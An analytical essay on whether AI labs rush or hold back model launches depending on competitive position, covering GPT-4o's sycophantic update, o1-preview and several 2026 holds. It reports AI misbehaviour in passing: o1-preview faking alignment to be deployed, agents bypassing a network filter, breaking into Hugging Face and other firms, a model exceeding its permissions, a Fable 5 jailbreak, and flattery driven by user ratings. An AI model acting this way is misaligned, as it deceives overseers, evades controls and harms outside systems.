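A firm may rush a launch whether it is ahead, level or behind. If it spends more than it earns, it has to keep raising money, and investors want to see something new. If its managers have set a target for user growth, they will want to release any update that improves the figures. If it has announced a launch date, it will want to meet that date. A firm that often gives in to these pressures may come to treat haste as normal.

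OpenAI is the main example. Its critics say it rushed ChatGPT when the unreleased GPT-4 put it far ahead, GPT-4o when it was level with its rivals, and o3 and GPT-5.2 when it was slightly behind Google. Since they make the same accusation in all three positions, OpenAI's position is probably not the cause of any rushing.

This argument has two weaknesses. When OpenAI was slightly behind Google, the gap was under three months, which counts as level under the definition used here. Reporters also know a great deal about OpenAI. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Other firms may rush just as often without reporters finding out. Launches that no rival's launch seems to explain, such as the April 2025 update to GPT-4o and the 2024 release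 of o1, are more useful evidence.

### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Many users soon complained that the chatbot was flattering them absurdly. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential.

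AI researchers call this fault sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that the model also confirmed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which could be dangerous for someone in poor mental health.

The problem came from the training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several signals, such as correctness and safety. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably rewarded flattery. It probably also weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

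As an invented example, suppose that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs give them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on the thumbs,

honest answer's score = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering answer's score = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

The honest answer scores higher overall when w is below one third. Above that, training makes the model more flattering, even though the honest answer still scores higher on the main signal. OpenAI thought several changes had together caused this effect, including some to the chatbot's memory, although each had looked beneficial alone.

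OpenAI's standard tests generally went well, and so did a trial with a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, but here the user was the person at risk. None of OpenAI's launch checks tested for sycophancy. The only warning came from in-house experts who try out each new model. Some of them felt that this one was "slightly off". OpenAI trusted the figures and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

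Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI said that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, and that some experts were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal results. OpenAI (2024) had already acknowledged the general risk in the o1 system card of September 2024, warning that training models to satisfy users might make their answers "overly agreeable".

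By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided the new version wasn't good enough. It changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also promised to add a sycophancy test, consider letting volunteers try some versions early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

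OpenAI overrode a warning, which is one sign of a rush. But neither OpenAI's account nor later newspaper reports mention a deadline or give a rival's launch as the reason. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro a month earlier, but OpenAI had retaken first place on the ECI with o3 eight days before the update. The update therefore counts here as a bad launch decision but not a rushed launch. A longer trial might well have produced the same good figures, because its users liked the new version. A delay would have helped if OpenAI had used it to finish a sycophancy test its staff were already developing.

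### The pressure for daily users

By April 2025, the share of users who returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that, in the trial, users of the new version were more likely to return daily.

A Wall Street Journal article, reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), traced the problem further back. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions trained heavily on these choices were hardly better at science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LMArena, the leaderboard on which Meta later promoted Llama 4. Some employees warned that relying too much on users' choices could make the model unsafe, but OpenAI kept relying on them in later updates. One person who had worked on the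 model called the rise in daily users a "wow" bump.

This is better evidence for the view than the April update alone, because the same pressure shaped about a year of updates. The pressure also affected the fix. Altman admitted that the late March version OpenAI restored was too flattering as well. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

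They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The April update cannot explain most of the cases, since it was public for less than a week. OpenAI and some experts also question how often a chatbot causes such a crisis. Many users valued the warmth that critics thought dangerous. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI was about to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, and some protested.

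### o1 and the funding round

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. Two days earlier, The Information had reported, citing two sources, that OpenAI was bringing the release forward from the autumn (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI’s most advanced AI model Strawberry to launch earlier than planned*, 2024). OpenAI was also looking for investors, as SiliconANGLE reported the day before the launch (*OpenAI reportedly seeking $6.5B investment at $150B valuation*, 2024). On 2 October, OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, roughly double its February valuation (Mathews, *IT’S OFFICIAL*, 2024).

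The source who told Kahn and colleagues that Altman wanted to impress these investors also said Altman pushed for a release almost as soon as OpenAI had trained the model. Many teams under Mira Murati thought the model was not yet a proper product. About two weeks after the launch, Murati and two other senior managers announced their departures on the same day. One of them, Barret Zoph, ran the team that was reportedly still fine-tuning o1. The company seems to have been under strain, but Altman said the three had decided independently, and Murati's spokesperson denied that hurried launches had influenced her decision.

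OpenAI's system card, published on launch day, describes more testing than the complaints might suggest. Outside red teamers had had access to successive versions since early August. Apollo Research found that during a test, o1-preview sometimes pretended to share its developer's goals so that it would be deployed, although Apollo did not think the model could cause a catastrophe this way.

METR had less time. It received an early version on 26 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September, and finished testing on 9 September. o1-preview did no better at working independently than the best public model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But METR could not confidently say how capable the model might become with better supporting software, because small improvements had already raised its results substantially and many of its remaining failures looked fixable. A longer test might have reduced that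 uncertainty.

The model also changed after OpenAI had run most of its own tests. A near-final version solved 26.7% of a set of high-school-level hacking puzzles, while a final version solved 43%. OpenAI reported both figures, and neither was high enough to raise the model's cyber risk rating above "low". OpenAI told the Financial Times in 2025 that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the released models, but that was not true of this result.

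OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December, twelve weeks after the preview. This time red teamers had versions from October until early December. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government institutes, also tested a version and gave OpenAI their first findings before the release. METR again worked with an earlier checkpoint, and OpenAI (2024) described the version it used in its own risk tests as "near-final". thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, complained that the system card was largely about other versions, and said OpenAI had not given a substantive answer when asked.

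The o1-preview launch was probably rushed, at least as a product, though members of the board's safety committee defended the testing. Two unnamed people said that OpenAI had moved the launch date, and another said that Altman had overruled staff. METR had six days with the preview version, but nobody has shown that OpenAI had planned to give it longer.

### Launches and money

The claim that OpenAI launched o1-preview to impress investors rests on one unnamed source and the timing of the launch. A company can show investors an unreleased model privately, so it doesn't need a public launch to prove the model is good. But a successful launch would show investors that customers want it. No public document links the launch date to a deadline in the funding round.

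By December 2024 OpenAI had the money but still worked to a demanding schedule. It released the full o1 during its "12 days of Shipmas", a series of daily product announcements (Oreskovic and Clifford, Fortune, 2025). A daily schedule makes it awkward to postpone one product, although OpenAI could presumably have changed the order. There is no evidence that the schedule shortened any test.

A columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2026) argued that OpenAI and Anthropic both launched products that spring to prepare to go public. The columnist may be right about the aim, but did not show that either firm cut a test to achieve it. If both firms did launch for this reason, the cause would be a shared pressure rather than a habit peculiar to OpenAI.

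### Whether competition sets the growth targets

Someone who thinks position matters can reply that firms set growth targets because they have competitors. There is good evidence for this from late 2025. That October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "code orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI had also aimed for a billion weekly users by then but missed that target, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

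In the code red memo of December, Altman called for "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should be at the top of leaderboards such as LMArena. Seven months after the April update, competition with Google had led OpenAI to rely more on training from user feedback, the kind of training that had gone wrong in that update. OpenAI said it had changed its training to keep this feedback from becoming too influential, and that it balanced the feedback with expert review.

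The April 2025 update is less directly connected with competition. In autumn 2024 OpenAI wrote a strategy for ChatGPT for the first half of 2025, which became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. According to Laptop Mag's *An internal OpenAI doc reveals exactly how ChatGPT may become your "super-assistant"*, the strategy covered how to defeat established competitors. OpenAI therefore had rivals in mind when it planned that period, even if none of them prompted the update.

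But in early 2023, when it had a large lead, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Turley recalled that this was controversial because researchers did not see why usage mattered. The 2025 strategy also treated human interaction as a competitor, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sees human interaction as a competitor to ChatGPT's super assistant ambitions*. A company that thinks this way would want people to use its chatbot more even if no other firm made one. Competition seems to have made OpenAI's targets more urgent, but it was probably not the only reason for them.

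### Do firms keep their habits?

If a firm's habits matter more than its position, it should behave much the same when its position changes. OpenAI's treatment of outside testers partly fits this view. OpenAI gave ARC unfinished versions of GPT-4 when it was far ahead, and gave METR an unfinished o1 when its lead was much smaller. METR also had about two weeks with the versions of o1-preview and about the same with o3, although OpenAI was raising money before the first launch and had just lost first place to Google before the second.

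Other evidence counts against this view. OpenAI's managers hurried ChatGPT but were patient with GPT-4 in the same months. Google was cautious with LaMDA for a long time, then hurried Bard once a rival threatened its search business.

A firm's habits may also change with its staff. According to Kahn and colleagues, OpenAI grew from fewer than 800 employees to almost 1,800 between Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023 and October 2024, many of them from large technology companies, and nearly half of its safety researchers left within six months. This could explain why it tested GPT-4o for less time than GPT-4. But its lead had also nearly disappeared between the two launches, so the shorter testing could be due to the change in the company, the change in its position, or both.

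If the view is right, firms should also behave differently under similar pressure. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, three years before OpenAI added one to its launch checks. That looks like a difference in habits, although Anthropic relied more on business customers and so had less reason to seek daily visits. Google and xAI are a closer match because they were almost equally far behind before their 2025 launches. xAI took nearly twice as long as Google to publish a model card, but both were late and xAI was a much younger company, so the difference supports the view only modestly.

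OpenAI's position worsened again in 2026. Altman told TIME that "we fell behind where we wanted to be", and Anthropic's reported annual revenue rate had passed $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026). This gave OpenAI more reason to hurry, but in August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it promised to put safety first. This serious accident may have changed its habits, or at least what it said in public. But if supporters of the view can explain any change in behaviour as a change of habit, the view no longer predicts anything. They need to say beforehand which habits they expect to last.

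## Launches that were delayed, restricted or withheld

To tell whether a firm's position makes it rush, we need to know where firms stood when they put off, limited or cancelled a launch, as well as when they rushed one. Suppose that eight of ten rushed launches came from level firms. If eight of ten careful launches did too, the figures would be evidence that firms are usually level, but not that close competition causes haste.

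These cases have their own bias, because a firm that delays a model for safety has good reason to announce it, while a firm whose model is weak would rather say nothing or call the delay caution. Governments can also force a delay, which is little evidence of how willing the firm was to wait.

| Hold | Firm's position | Who decided, and the reason given | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first chatbot, 2022 | Early in chatbots, behind the unreleased GPT-4 | Anthropic, to do safety research and avoid speeding up a race | OpenAI released the first popular chatbot |
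| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Far ahead in hacking, less clearly ahead overall | Anthropic, to prevent cyberattacks | Four months of wider sales |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Roughly level with OpenAI | The US government, over a way round the safeguards | 19 days offline |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Roughly level with Anthropic | OpenAI, because of cyber risk | Pauses in training and limits on use |
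| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Behind Anthropic on one index | OpenAI, because the model exceeded its authority | A launch planned for October |
| Meta's Muse, 2026 | Probably trailing | Meta, for safety and security | Unknown |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | In the top two with OpenAI | Anthropic, to improve security and alignment | At least six weeks |

### Anthropic's first chatbot

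Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said that it did not want to speed up AI progress and was wary of demonstrating new abilities. It said it had begun to offer Claude to customers because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Claude came out in March 2023, on the same day as GPT-4.

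Anthropic worried mainly about how rivals would react, and less about what Claude itself could do. Former OpenAI employees told The Atlantic that a rumour about Claude led OpenAI to hurry ChatGPT. If they were right, keeping Claude private did not prevent the reaction Anthropic feared. Nobody can calculate how much Anthropic lost by letting OpenAI release the first popular chatbot.

Anthropic was also cautious about releasing a model only while it would have been more capable than any available to the public. Once OpenAI had released such a model, Anthropic saw less reason to wait.

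### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not make the model generally available. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software and in open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) lists Apple, Google and Microsoft among the twelve launch partners. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations at the launch and about 150 more in June.

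thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, calls it the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer initially kept from the public altogether. Google's LaMDA and Anthropic's own first chatbot are counterexamples, but the reason this time was more specific. Given a program and a short instruction, Mythos Preview could read the code, guess where it might fail, test the guess and write a working attack. Britain's AI Security Institute found that it solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, though nobody was defending the network. On a US government test of writing such attacks, Mosk reports, it scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model.

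Anthropic's overall lead is harder to establish. An analysis by the writer Ramez Naam found that Mythos moved Anthropic from well below OpenAI's models to narrowly above them, according to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3*. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the comparison meant much. Amodei's estimate was higher. In October he wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*). He had an interest in making both the lead and the sacrifice sound large. At 14 ECI points a year, four months of progress is 4.7 points, so if the lead was as narrow as Naam thought, Anthropic risked losing all of it by waiting.

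Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* raised two less flattering explanations: that "most dangerous" had become a way of advertising "most powerful", and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve such a large model to everyone. In June, Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5, which passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to the weaker Opus 4.8. This suggests that safety was at least part of the reason, because a firm short only of computing power would have limited how much people used the model, whatever they asked about. Anthropic may still have been short of computing power in April.

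Mosk's study gives some idea of what the restriction achieved. Compared with Chinese and Russian technology firms that had no access, the Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of software flaws they disclosed. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, because the firms disclosed many more flaws while the number exploited did not change. It is reassuring that this number did not rise, since disclosing a flaw can help attackers as well as defenders. The study cannot show what attackers would have done with an open release. Anthropic also chose which firms took part, and the Chinese firms in the comparison work under different disclosure rules.

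### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 only a few days after making it public. On 12 June the US Commerce Department had ordered the company to obtain permission before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a less restricted related model. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic opposed the order, but said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

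The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had uncovered only a few minor, known flaws, and that GPT-5.5 could find such flaws too. Anthropic had also tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with outsiders, including the US government. It warned that applying the same standard to every firm "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

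Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Gokkoyun (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. In a letter seen by Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, he wrote that the company had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks". Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. Mythos 5 returned only for vetted American organisations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026)

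Most of what the public knows about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had a product to defend, so outsiders can't judge whether the order was justified. Either way, Anthropic did not choose the suspension. OpenAI did not choose to restrict GPT-5.6 on its own either. Altman said in late June that, at the government's request, OpenAI would first offer the model only to partners approved by the administration.

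### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached "critical", its highest level of cyber risk, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). *Path to Astra* says the company also stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Greg Brockman said OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security (Business Today, *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).

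OpenAI confirmed the "critical" rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later, less than four weeks after its first warning. Selected organisations got access first, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Outsiders don't have the original schedule, so they can't tell how much later than planned the launch was.

On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI paused other training and testing of its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). By the end of the month it had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the version it judged not to have met the bar. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it had permission to do. OpenAI's researchers had raised safety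 concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*

This fault makes it hard to separate safety from quality. An agent that exceeds its instructions is dangerous, but customers would also consider it a bad product. OpenAI might have withheld the model for commercial reasons even if nobody had mentioned safety.

This is one of the most informative cases because OpenAI gave up its planned October launch just after falling behind on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, scored 58 on that index, compared with 53 for GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. OpenAI had already released version 6.2 of Astra by late November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

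### Meta's Muse, and delays for weak performance

Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and an example of a firm being careful on its own helped his argument. Meta had some reason for concern, since it had disclosed in August that a Muse model hacked another company during a security test because a configuration error had given the model internet access.

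Meta was probably behind at the time. Alberto wrote that month, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated progress at the frontier. If Zuckerberg's explanation is accurate, a firm can delay a launch for safety without being ahead. But his own statement is the main evidence, and Meta had earlier postponed Llama 4 because it did badly at reasoning and mathematics.

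That delay, like DeepSeek's with R2, is not evidence of caution. A firm that waits because its model is weak is protecting its reputation, and it may hurry the safety tests once the model is good enough. Delays caused by server shortages, as reportedly happened at OpenAI, are not evidence of caution either.

### 30 November 2026

Four years to the day after ChatGPT came out, Anthropic announced two holds at once. It had moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, because its safeguards were not strong enough to prevent misuse, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*

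The pretraining delay was meant to give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from theft and to improve its alignment (how well it follows human intentions). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. Mathur reported that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

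Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic can confirm that the delay happened, because no outsider saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. The same article does give some support for it, reporting that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus of 26 October that it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining for more than a month. A company can face legal action over a false statement in a prospectus. The date also means that Anthropic made the decision before its shares began trading on 19 November and before Google's latest release.

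Anthropic sacrificed less in the short run than the headlines implied. It had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so customers already had its newest products. A delay in pretraining affects launches only months later, when the finished model would have been ready. Amodei nevertheless described the holds as "costly delays", in a remark quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*

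At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points on the ECI, twice Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in August. If its rivals kept their pace, Anthropic could lose first place because of the delay. METR, which Anthropic had hired to examine its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025, so six weeks of progress on those tasks would have taken about twelve weeks a year earlier.

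Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after it announced the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The rise is a poor measure of what investors thought of the delay, because the shares were joining a major stock index that day, which forced some funds to buy them.

On the same day, OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and Brockman. The company said that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. It complained that it often had to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards, and called for shared standards so that careful firms would not lose out.

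Amodei has similarly called for Congress to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic will wait only 14 days on its own. The difference fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that a firm loses more when it holds back alone. It also suggests that Anthropic thinks the safe period is longer than the one it will observe by itself.

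thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost to itself. He adds that at other times it does not, and that sometimes it had no choice.

### Google's four models in seven weeks

Google did not announce a pause, and on 18 November it released Gemini 4 Neon, the fourth Gemini 4 model. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents it as a cheaper model for complex coding and analysis. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) dates all four models to mid-October or later, but Google had announced the first, Argon, on 30 September, with access for only some users. From that announcement to Neon's release, Google introduced a new model about every 16 days.

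Critics contrasted this pace with Anthropic's delay. As with GPT-4 and ChatGPT, however, release dates alone do not show how long testers had with each model.

No employee or outside tester appears to have said that Google shortened its tests of the Gemini 4 models, and no leaked schedule has come to light, so their launches don't count as rushed. Google's silence is only mildly reassuring, though. According to KTVU, a Gemini model broke into three companies during a test in May, and Google disclosed this in September only after the Wall Street Journal asked. If Google had cut a test in October, the public might not know yet.

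Google was third on Artificial Analysis's general index in mid-November, so if trailing firms rush, we would expect Google to have rushed. To test that, we would need to know when testers received each model and what Google did with their results.

### Two rules that depend on rivals

Two developers have written that their caution may depend on what competitors do. OpenAI added such a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, the day before it released o3. The company wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

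OpenAI said it would make the adjustment only after confirming that the risks had really changed and concluding that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

A reasonable argument for the clause is that once anyone can use a dangerous model, strict safeguards on a second one prevent less harm, because criminals will use the first. But safeguards stronger than a careless rival's may still be weak. If several firms adopted the same clause, each could lower its standards a little after another did, without breaking its own rules.

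Anthropic had previously promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026, it no longer promises to pause if it lacks a "significant lead" over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

The argument for this rule is that a firm that pauses when it is level lets a less careful one take the lead. The objection is that firms have rarely had a significant lead since GPT-4. Anthropic had none that month, judging by the scores of released models, so the promise would not have applied to it. But Amodei later said Anthropic was already holding back Mythos at the time, which may have given it the kind of lead the rule describes.

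Both firms have since gone further in public statements. In September Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He also said that older safety frameworks focused on the release of finished models, and that OpenAI now wrote a safety case, a reasoned argument that the work is safe, before important training runs. OpenAI had begun rewriting its own framework in August. The framework's clause on rivals is hard to reconcile with Altman's statement, and the new version will show which of the two OpenAI intends to follow.

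Amodei wrote in November that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". He did not make this conditional on Anthropic having a lead, but his essay does not change the policy. The policy sets a minimum, so Anthropic can still wait when it has no lead. The six-week delay went beyond what the policy appears to require, since Anthropic and OpenAI held the top two places on Artificial Analysis's index that month.

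### Whether a lead or a dangerous model makes firms wait

Some of the firms that held back these models were ahead in at least one respect. One explanation is that a leading firm can wait without falling behind. Another is that a leading firm is the first to have a model with an ability dangerous enough to hold back. The two explanations are difficult to separate because the firm that leads in capability will usually reach a dangerous level first.

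Anthropic's treatment of its own models supports the second explanation. In spring 2026 it withheld Mythos Preview but kept selling Opus models to the public. Its competitive position was the same in both cases, but the models differed in what they could do. When it released Fable 5, it again restricted dangerous subjects and left the rest of the model available.

OpenAI's behaviour supports the same conclusion. It was roughly level with Anthropic when it put conditions on Astra, and behind on one index when it shelved GPT-6.1. It had no comfortable lead in either case, but some of its models had broken into other companies' systems or ignored their limits. Big Technology also reported that in April, soon after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI planned to offer its own cybersecurity product only to a small group of partners.

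A lead may still affect how long a firm is willing to wait. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for about four months when no rival had a model as good at hacking. OpenAI released Astra within four weeks of its warning, when Anthropic was level or close behind. This is only one comparison, and Astra's safeguards may have been ready sooner. Money can also make waiting easier. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion when it announced its November delay, while OpenAI was still looking for investors when it reportedly hurried o1.

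The clearest test of why firms hold models back would be a trailing firm that builds a model as dangerous as Mythos Preview after others have released equally dangerous ones. If firms wait because of the danger, it should restrict the model as Anthropic did. If firms wait only when waiting won't hurt their competitive position, it should release the model quickly and point out that its rivals' models can do the same things. Meta's delay of Muse is the closest example so far, but Meta has not published enough about the model's abilities to show which explanation is right.

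## The launches counted by position

Eight of the launches described so far count as rushed, and three more, marked with asterisks in the table, are doubtful. The table grades the evidence that a firm hurried separately from the evidence of why it did. "Admission" includes official publications, such as a model card with a late date.

Capability is judged by the three-month rule. Market position is the firm's share of the business it was trying to win or defend, and belief is where managers seem to have thought the firm stood at the time.

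| Date | Firm and launch | Main sign of a rush | Evidence of haste | Evidence of the cause | Capability | Market | Own belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2022 | OpenAI, ChatGPT | Launch within weeks of reviving a shelved project | Admission | Several unnamed sources | Leader | No market yet | Level |
| Feb 2023 | Microsoft, Bing's chatbot | Missed review and a warning | Several unnamed sources | Internal recording | Leader, with OpenAI's model | Trailing | Trailing |
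| Mar 2023 | Google, Bard | Managers overrode reviewers | Admission | Internal documents | Trailing | Leader, in search | Trailing |
| May 2024 | OpenAI, GPT-4o | One week of tests before a fixed date | Admission | Several unnamed sources | Level | Leader | Level |
| Sept 2024 | OpenAI, o1-preview | Earlier date, staff overruled | Several unnamed sources | One unnamed source | Level, uncertain | Leader | Leader |
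| Feb 2025 | OpenAI, deep research* | Possibly an early date | Timing alone | Timing and a general promise | Level | Leader | Leader |
| Mar 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late model card | Admission | Admission | Trailing | Trailing | Level |
| Apr 2025 | Meta, Llama 4 | Launch before outside services ran it properly | Admission | Unnamed sources | Trailing | Unclear | Trailing |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI, o3 | Shorter tests than before | Admission | Several unnamed sources | Level | Leader | Leader |
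| July 2025 | xAI, Grok 4* | Late model card | Admission | Timing alone | Trailing | Trailing | Unknown |
| Dec 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.2* | Reportedly an earlier date | One reporter's sources | One reporter's sources | Level | Leader | Level |

Some of these labels are debatable. Microsoft led in capability only because it could use GPT-4. Google led in search when it released Bard but had no chatbot users. Meta gave Llama away, so its market share is hard to define.

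The capability label for o1-preview is the least certain. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 on the ECI, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had scored 127.6 that spring. The gap of 2.4 points equals nearly five months of progress at the older rate, but OpenAI had since released GPT-4o, which probably narrowed it. The evidence in the belief column is weak for every launch. The o3 entry relies on Altman's remark in January that OpenAI would keep a smaller lead than before, and he may have been less confident by April.

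### What the counts show

The first eight rows below cover only the eight clear cases. "Strong evidence" means that the evidence of haste has one of the two highest grades. Six launches meet that standard.

| Measure | Leader | Level | Trailing | Not placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, three-month rule | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Market | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Own belief | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Capability, strong evidence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
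| Market, strong evidence | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Own belief, strong evidence | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Capability, one-month rule | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Capability, six-month rule | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Capability, three-month rule, with doubtful cases | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The totals are the same whether the launches are counted by capability or by belief, but this is a coincidence. Only Bard, GPT-4o and Llama 4 have the same label on both measures.

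If we judge firms by market position, four launches seem to support the view that leaders rush and two count against it. The count becomes three each if we judge Google, which launched Bard, by its position in chatbots instead of search.

The number of launches counted as level depends almost entirely on the threshold. It is zero under the one-month rule, three under the three-month rule and four under the six-month rule. Including the doubtful cases raises the six-month count to seven of the eleven launches. The choice of threshold can therefore make the view that evenly matched firms rush look strong or very weak.

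Trailing firms account for a slightly larger share, three of six, when only launches with strong evidence are counted. If the evidence of the cause must also be strong, only Bard and Gemini 2.5 Pro remain. Google was trailing in capability both times, but two launches by one firm are too few to support a general rule. The only known fault in the Gemini 2.5 Pro launch was in its documentation.

Under all three thresholds, the eight clear cases include at least two leaders and at least two trailing firms, so both kinds of firm have rushed launches.

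OpenAI has four of the eight launches, Google has two, and Microsoft and Meta have one each. Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek have none in this count. If the doubtful cases are included, OpenAI has six of eleven and xAI has one. OpenAI's lead is uncertain, because it has neither of the two launches with strong evidence of both haste and cause.

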